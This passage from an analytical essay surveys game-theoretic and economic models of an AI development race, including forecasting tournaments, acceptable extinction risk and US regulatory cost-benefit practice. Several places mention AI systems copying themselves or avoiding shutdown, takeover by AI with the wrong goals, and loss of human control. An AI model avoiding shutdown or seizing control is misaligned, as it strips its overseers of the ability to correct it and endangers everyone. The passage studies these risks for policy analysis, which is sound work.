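Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

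| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. More surprisingly, information can make it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it takes more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, so it takes few precautions if the second team is close behind. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities have neither of these reasons to take risks.

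More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

Restraint is safer when a team knows that its rival is keeping its precautions, but harder when it knows that the rival has nearly caught up. Teams in the model can't observe one another's precautions or promise to keep them, so they get only the second, harmful kind of knowledge. This is why the results seem to clash with the assurance game, where rivals need to know more about each other. The teams also cannot decline to race, and Abraham and colleagues note that the model leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest.

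### Promises near the finish line

Rivals that deal with each other for years can punish a broken promise. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, works out when this is enough. Suppose the same game repeats in every period, and cooperation ends for good once anyone detects a breach. If there are no false alarms, restraint holds when

G / v ≤ ψδ / (1 − δ)

Here G is what a player gains by racing alone for one period, v is how much better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, ψ is the probability of detecting a breach, and δ is the weight players give to the next period relative to the present one. In the two-developer example with L at 300, G is 20 and v is 45. If every breach is detected, mutual restraint can last when the developers give the next period at least 31% of the weight of the present one. If only one breach in ten is detected, the required weight rises to 82%.

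A race for a decisive prize may not have a next period, however. In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Let p be the probability that it does not arrive. If each country has to stick to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is what a country earns in each round while both are careful, and F is what it would earn by racing alone. Suppose the bracket comes to 10, so that the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, and that careful development earns 2 more per round. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 17%. A racing country could easily earn more in the meantime, from better products for instance, and then restraint would not be stable at all. On this account promises get weaker as the goal gets nearer, which is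 probably when haste is most dangerous.

Some bargains can enforce themselves because each side loses something valuable by breaking them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that when the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate.

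### Who decides inside a country?

So far we have treated each country or company as a single player with a single L. In practice, groups with different amounts at stake compete to shape a government's position. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

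A safety rule might cost each of five companies $200 million and benefit each of 100 million citizens by $20. The total benefit would be twice the total cost. Yet each company would find it worthwhile to spend $10 million on defeating the rule, even if the other four spent nothing. A citizen has only $20 at stake, knows that one donation will hardly affect the outcome, and will get the benefit anyway if other people win it. Olson thought that large groups usually organise only when members get something extra, such as the insurance or journals that a professional association provides.

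The same imbalance can block a useful technology. An established industry threatened by a cheaper product has the concentrated stake, while each of its millions of customers would save only a little. Olson's argument predicts which groups will be well organised, but those groups may push for too little caution or too much.

Companies should also find it easier to agree, including on restraint, when there are few of them. But firms that can coordinate on one thing can coordinate on others. Dasdan points out that a group of firms able to agree on shorter working hours could also fix prices.

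When a policy would create more gains than losses, the winners could in principle pay the losers to accept it. This idea extends the Coase theorem, under which people with clear property rights and no bargaining costs will reach an efficient deal whoever holds the rights at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argued that politics so often fails to work this way because those who control the state cannot bind themselves to keep a promise, since nobody above them can enforce it as a court enforces private contracts.

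Suppose a new technology would bring 100 in benefits to most of a country but leave its ruling group 30 worse off in income and influence. The winners could offer the rulers 40 in yearly instalments. But if the technology also shifts power to the winners, they will have little reason to keep paying after that shift. The rulers can see this coming and block the technology. If the rulers demand the money up front, the winners have to worry that they will take it and block the technology anyway.

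A harmful technology can survive for the same reason. If it is worth 30 to its builders and costs everyone else 100, the public could pay the builders 40 to stop, and both sides would gain. But if the builders close their laboratories, they lose their bargaining power, and a later government may end the payments. If they keep the laboratories open, they can take the money and start again.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports a laboratory test of this idea. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more ways than others and even if using them meant handing over political power. The experiment supports the mechanism but cannot show how often it explains real governments' decisions.

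The legal scholar Simon Chesterman made a related argument about AI in 2023. According to Dasdan, he held that the actors best placed to regulate AI are the least interested in doing so, while those who most want regulation have the least power to bring it about. He blamed the shift of power from governments to companies, states' fear of regulating too aggressively, and ineffective international bodies. The two-developer example suggests why even leaders who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else could have little interest in regulation. Its thresholds rise in proportion to the prize, so a company head for whom the prize is worth 1,000 would race against a careful rival until L reached 5,000.

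### Is it rational to race to advanced AI?

Investors facing great uncertainty should normally wait for better information. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan writes that the United States and China have instead sped up AGI development, even while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

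Scholars disagree about whether such haste is rational. In a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly meets five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: there are many independent actors; each can hold back or accelerate; accelerating harms the others; each does better by accelerating, whatever the others do, although all would prefer universal restraint; and nobody can easily enforce an agreement. Dasdan gives AI a higher "tragedy" score than climate change or nuclear weapons, but he bases the scores on his own gradings.

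Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply to people who want their country to race, and conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them in three steps:

| Result for one country | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
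|---|---|---|---|---|
| It alone races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Counting the dangers leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. After the doubts about the prize are added, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so it has nothing to gain from restraint. Restraint becomes attractive only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of what countries could achieve by cooperating. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being feasible. They could have made a stronger case by also lowering the payoff for racing alone to reflect the dangers. In the two-developer example, the lone racer's extra risk turns the dilemma into an assurance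 game.

Even in the last column, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They thought the world was not yet in a real AGI race in 2025, partly because governments were investing relatively little, and that the argument would be weaker if that had changed.

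The two papers make different assumptions about winning. Dasdan supposes that the first developer could capture a whole market or a decisive strategic lead, and that those who hold back could fall behind permanently. But he also argues that leads may be temporary, since rivals can copy, steal or rediscover a breakthrough, and that even likely winners should therefore prefer restraint. The second claim weakens the first, because a prize that rivals can soon copy is less worth racing for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country could dominate the others only if it were far ahead of them. They doubt that any country could gain such a lead, because AI companies cannot keep out the best state-backed thieves and a desperate rival might sabotage or even bomb data centres. They accept that AI systems that rapidly improve AI could create a large lead, but such speed would also make it more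 likely that nobody controlled the result.

Both papers take the problem of control seriously. Dasdan assumes that advanced AI built without adequate safety measures would threaten everyone, including the winner of the race, but does not estimate how likely this is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of society, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions addresses only the first. Supporters of racing argue that slowing down would also delay safety work, because researchers need advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that doubling the speed of development would halve the time researchers have with each generation of systems, and that laws and treaties cannot be sped up in the same way.

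Dasdan's argument faces a difficulty because a greater danger strengthens everyone's preference for universal restraint but also makes racing alone less attractive. A true prisoner's dilemma needs a danger that is serious but not too serious, as when L is below 500. In his revised version, Dasdan leaves open whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, expresses this dividing line as a probability. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, and neither side gains or loses when neither builds, the game becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% when k is 1, 10% when k is 9, and 1% when k is 99. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. Fear of losing the race does not change the threshold, but it does mean each side needs more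 confidence that the other will stop. One reader objected that a leader might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make k much smaller.

Any agreement would then depend on verification. Hunter Ash, a supporter of AI development quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas those who fear AGI believe that building it is the same act as using it. A country that learns of a secret project too late cannot retaliate, so inspectors would have to discover cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

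Dasdan doubts that rivals could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, because developers can copy AI models instantly, hide training runs and present military work as civilian. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful, since the most advanced systems still require huge data centres that are relatively easy to monitor. They and Dasdan accept that more efficient methods could make monitoring harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also admit that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a major power that cheats. They want inspectors to learn as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying. This would also avoid the harm that Armstrong and colleagues found when rivals know how close the race is.

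Countries might instead threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but risks escalation to nuclear war, and they are unsure whether it is wise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however the race unfolds, rather than trying to win or slow it. A government could follow this advice without knowing which game it was in, but any danger that comes from haste itself would remain.

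## Can the costs and benefits of a possible catastrophe be added up?

Rivals race when the prize is large compared with what they themselves would lose in a catastrophe. A society that decides for all its members has to count everybody's gains and losses. Cost-benefit analysis does this by adding up the expected gains and losses of each choice on one scale, usually money, and comparing the totals.

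Suppose a technology brings a gain of B if all goes well and a loss of L in a catastrophe, which has probability p. Its expected value is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive, so the society should proceed, when

p < B / (B + L)

The threshold of 1/(k + 1) for two countries racing to build AGI is the same formula, with L equal to k times B.

### A break-even risk for the United States

The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year. A technology that permanently raised this by 10% would add $3 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, which makes a dollar next year worth 3% less than a dollar now, these gains are worth $3 trillion/0.03, or about $100 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. The break-even risk, at which the expected gain equals the expected loss, is then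 100/3,400, or about 3%.

This result is sensitive to the assumed growth and discount rates. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the extra tenth grows with it, which raises the gain to $300 trillion and the break-even risk to about 8%. With no growth and a discount rate of 6%, the break-even risk falls to 1.5%. The calculation is also lopsided, because it includes gains to people not yet born but only the deaths of people already alive.

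The value of a life is the least certain number. Economists infer it from choices about small risks. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million and on average one dies, so the implied value of a life is $10 million. Government agencies use such values when they review safety rules. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives about $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American.

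People demand more for each extra percentage point of risk as the risk grows, partly because they can't use the money if they die. Valuing a life at $10 million therefore doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for that amount, or that many people would play Russian roulette for a sixth of it. People also can't spend more than they own to avoid a risk, and $3,300 trillion is 110 years of American output. That figure could therefore be less than people would demand for accepting the risk, but more than they could pay to avoid it. It also leaves out whatever people would lose if nobody survived them. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but he notes that many people see extinction differently.

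### Whose probability?

A break-even risk of 3% can guide a decision only when there is an estimate of the actual risk to compare it with. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, had 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts estimate the chances of various disasters. Participants could earn money by persuading one another.

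According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimates for extinction caused by AI as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. In the American illustration, the superforecasters' estimate is far below the break-even risk and the experts' is almost exactly on it, so two people could agree on every dollar value and still disagree about whether to proceed.

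Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped the two groups would converge, but few participants changed their minds. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly, 11 on each side. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after eight weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their views had shifted for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

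Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The concerned group argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

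Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would help settle the argument. One of the best was a finding by independent testers that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected that learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. One reader of the 2022 tournament's report noticed that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds rather than percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

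All these forecasts are now several years old, so some of the shorter-range ones can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the advances that happened an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Some later forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on a test of very hard mathematics, though it was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

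The sceptics' low estimates of extinction risk rested partly on the assumption that change is slow. That assumption now looks weaker, though the sceptics could be wrong about the speed of AI and still be right about extinction. Faster progress also brings the benefits closer, so it doesn't automatically favour stopping. People who disagree widely about the probability of extinction may disagree less about policy. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

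### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, replaces the fixed dollar amounts with a model of how much people value becoming richer. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the "years" really measure how intensively society uses AI. Another year is worthwhile as long as

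δ × v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the limit falls to 5, which v already exceeds, so society should not start.

How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If c is consumption, with today's level set to 1, then v is 6 + ln c and reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years of AI, over which the total extinction risk is 33%. When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Then v is 7c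 − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%.

These curves also let us check the American illustration. If extinction eliminates all future well-being, including that of later generations, a permanent 10% rise in consumption justifies a risk of only about 1.5%, half the earlier figure.

In a second model, society faces the extinction risk once, at the start. If it survives, it enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

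| | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | The same, with half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, unlimited consumption raises well-being from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually make people richer too, and allowing for this halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

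The prospect of cures justifies much more risk than the prospect of wealth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same 10% risk of catastrophe if one expects AI to make people rich and the other expects it to cure cancer.

Jones counts the welfare of everyone, including people not yet born, but gives less weight to later years. When γ is 3 and consumption is unlimited, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI brings no cures, because the lost future counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%. Births continue as before, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and Jones adds up the welfare of all the extra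 people. In his simpler example, without endless growth, doubling the length of lives would double the number of people alive at any time, and somebody who cared only about total welfare would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust total welfare as a measure.

Extra consumption means more to poor people than to rich people, so in the model poor people should accept more risk. The elites who make such decisions are mostly rich, and a gamble that seems sensible to them may not seem sensible to others.

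Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds it and, after a 2025 correction to its code, finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Can society learn by waiting?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how society learns whether a new technology will prove disastrous. The technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy. It may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, and if so, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. Nobody knows at the start whether this disaster will happen, but each year without one slightly lowers the probability that it will. In their example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after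 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the technology when its extra output this year exceeds the product of three things: the probability that disaster strikes this year, the probability that the sector would then be stuck, and the lasting loss if it were. The probability of disaster falls over time while the extra output grows, so every sector eventually switches, starting with those where the technology could do the least harm.

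Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, but almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. By their formula, 78% of sectors should be using the technology after 40 years in the first case, but only 30% in the second.

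In the model, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth means the technology should be adopted faster.

In the model, welfare means the welfare of one representative household, which discounts the future at 4% a year and cares only about average outcomes. The model excludes extinction and does not separate citizens into winners and losers. Firms, however, have their own interests and adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others.

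The case for patience depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast however little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and accept that it may be wrong. If people discover dangers mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and early trials in a few sectors could be worth the risk. The economist Joshua Gans finds that, in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. This is plausible for ordinary accidents, but a company has little reason to fear lawsuits over a disaster if no one would be left to sue.

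### What do people alive today stand to gain?

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares creating superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The comparison rests on the fact that nearly everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. About 170,000 people die every day.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch lengthens the average life when

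(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success meant only 60 years of life instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom also considers, the formulas in his appendix make the longer life worth about 33 years and the shorter one about 18, so the threshold drops to 44%.

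A choice between launching now and never launching is unrealistic, so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. For each year of delay, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. If launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 8 months. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. The 3% discount rate lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

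Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years. But such a pause may be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines pauses that must keep the danger below a fixed ceiling and meet a deadline. In one scenario, even a pause that began immediately would need 35.5 months of learning, but the schedule allows only 12. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work towards the military or less scrupulous countries, or become permanent.

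Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Among them, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gave priority to the worst off would favor launching even sooner. The answer depends largely on whom we count. In 2003 Bostrom showed that if all possible future people matter, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He does not claim that counting only living people is right all things considered, or that his analysis supports any particular policy.

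Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong objected that people alive today have interests beyond the length and quality of their own lives, because they care about their children and about whether humanity survives. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were serving current citizens than all possible future ones, since they leave debts for later generations to pay. His reply describes how governments act but doesn't show what they ought to count. Other readers pointed out that the paper's calculation omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, and that research on ageing might save many of the same lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would be a good reason to wait longer.

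### Can the worst cases swamp the calculation?

A catastrophe can vary in size, so the sum of costs and benefits depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the harm grows. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in 2009.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. When γ is 2, the harm in the first three cases is roughly 10, 100 and 1,000. Each case therefore adds about 0.1 to the expected harm, and since the list never ends, the total is infinite. If the probabilities fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the cases would add about 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would be about 0.11.

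A probability distribution has a fat tail when the probability of a disaster shrinks only slowly as the disaster gets larger. Weitzman argued that people who know little about a danger should expect a fat tail, because they have too few observations to rule out extremes. His "dismal theorem" implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce such a risk, though he didn't take this literally. He concluded that a cost-benefit result may depend mostly on how the analyst handles disasters nobody has ever seen, and that economists should be much less confident about such results.

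The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special assumptions, and that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent an asteroid impact, however unlikely. Another economist, Robert Pindyck, pointed out that the infinity disappears once there is a limit to how bad things can get, and that the answer then depends on where that limit lies.

One way to limit the harm is to assume that no outcome can be worse than death, which makes the harm finite even for extinction. Jones gives being dead a value of zero, and when γ is 2, well-being in his model falls below zero once consumption drops under a seventh of today's level. The infinite total in the example therefore comes from treating extreme poverty as vastly worse than death. But the limit should not be set at death if AI could bring about the servitude that Bostrom's readers fear, because that could be worse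 than death.

Potential gains can also dominate the calculation. When γ is 1 or less, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. Markus Academy (2023), summarizing a lecture by Jones, notes that AI differs from nuclear technology in offering incredible benefits alongside the danger. An analyst who caps only the gains or only the losses has largely determined the answer in advance.

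### Is precaution a better rule?

The precautionary principle is meant for dangers that science has not yet proved. Its weak form is only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Expected value leads to the same conclusion. If the expected costs and benefits of a technology are equal at a 3% risk of catastrophe, a 5% risk is reason enough to stop, although the catastrophe will probably not happen.

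The strong form of the precautionary principle requires society to restrict a technology until its developers show that it is safe. This pushes the acceptable risk close to zero, whatever the benefits. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market may kill patients it would have saved, and stopping nuclear power may mean burning more coal. He argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and ignore others.

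Sunstein nevertheless defends a narrower rule for catastrophes. When people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, a strategy called maximin. He adds that they should still consider what the precaution costs and what dangers it creates. Without such limits, maximin leads to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi observed that someone who always followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

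Sunstein's rule fits mirror bacteria well, since a ban would give up little. It is harder to apply to AI, because Bostrom argues that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, including engineered diseases. If he is right, both building it and forgoing it could end in catastrophe. Maximin cannot then choose between them unless one catastrophe is clearly worse, and asking which is more likely means estimating the probabilities that maximin is meant to avoid. Sunstein's rule gives more support to a short delay for safety testing, which sacrifices much less than a ban and postpones that protection without giving it up.

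## What can agencies, courts and legislatures decide?

Expected value, maximin and the precautionary principle are ways of reasoning that take effect only when an institution with legal authority applies them. In a democracy, that institution is usually an agency, a court or a legislature.

| | Who can start a decision | What evidence they must weigh | Who can block the result |
|---|---|---|---|
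| Agency | The agency itself, within its legal powers, or the president | Usually costs, benefits and alternatives | The president's staff, courts, the next administration |
| Court | Someone with an injury the law recognises | Whatever the parties present | Higher courts, or legislators who change the law |
| Legislature | Any member | Nothing in particular | Every chamber or official whose consent the constitution requires |

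The United States has an unusually full public record of decisions about powerful technologies, because its agencies publish their calculations and opponents challenge them in court.

### How an American agency weighs a rule

A federal agency can regulate only under a power that Congress has given it, and it must also satisfy the White House. Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866. An agency sends each significant draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small part of the president's budget office. If a rule affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, the order requires a full analysis of the rule and its main alternatives. The agency should adopt the rule only if the benefits "justify" the costs. This is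 looser than requiring the benefits to exceed the costs in dollars, because it leaves room for benefits that nobody can price. The office can return a draft it finds unconvincing, so in practice the president can veto most rules.

Circular A-4 is the manual for these analyses. Under its 2003 edition, agencies were to discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year, and a 2023 revision replaced these with a default rate of 2%. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion in 50 years counts as $34 billion today at 7%, $228 billion at 3% and $372 billion at 2%. The revision therefore made it easier to justify precautions against distant harms, but it also gave more weight to the distant benefits of any technology that a rule might hold back.

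The new edition had little time to have any effect. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump signed an order to revoke it and bring back the 2003 edition (White House, 2025). Susan Dudley, a former head of the regulatory office, told E&E News that this was "the right thing to do" (*Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*).

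The same order requires agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that Executive Order 12866 remains in effect but now works very differently. If an agency has run out of rules it is willing to repeal, a limit on the number of rules can block a new one whose benefits far exceed its costs.

The 2003 manual suggests several ways to handle risks whose probability is unknown. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, agencies should estimate how likely each outcome is, asking panels of experts where data are missing. If the science is too uncertain for that, they can describe several scenarios without assigning probabilities. They can also calculate a break-even point, the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a rule's cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and aims to prevent a disaster that would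 cost $500 billion. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism. Officials must still judge whether the rule would lower the risk by that much, and people who disagree as widely as the forecasters of AI extinction would often give opposite answers.

### Asbestos, 1979 to 2026

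Scientists had agreed that asbestos causes cancer long before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started work on a ban in 1979. In 1989 the agency ordered nearly all asbestos products off the market in stages. It expected the ban to save 148 to 202 lives by 2000 at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million per life.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban. At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave enough protection. The judges found that the agency had compared a total ban with doing nothing and had not properly assessed milder measures. They also examined products individually. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved, many times the average for the whole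 ban. The judges also found that EPA had not fully considered the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might work less well.

EPA had also counted only the lives saved up to 2000 and treated any saved later as an additional, unquantified benefit. The judges replied that unquantified benefits can decide a close case but cannot make up for a weak one. This is reasonable for asbestos, because an agency can estimate how many people it harms. But if a technology's main danger is an unprecedented catastrophe, the same reasoning would exclude most of the argument for regulating it.

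After the ruling, EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law until 2019. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA must ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable and consider it only when choosing a remedy. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine makers up to 12 years to convert their plants.

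In June 2025, the EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the lawsuits against the new asbestos ban while it considered changes that could take two and a half years (*EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers*, Bloomberg Tax, 2025). It dropped the plan three weeks later (*EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). Chemical industry associations argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. At the hearing, the judges asked only whether any of the challengers had the right to sue (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026).

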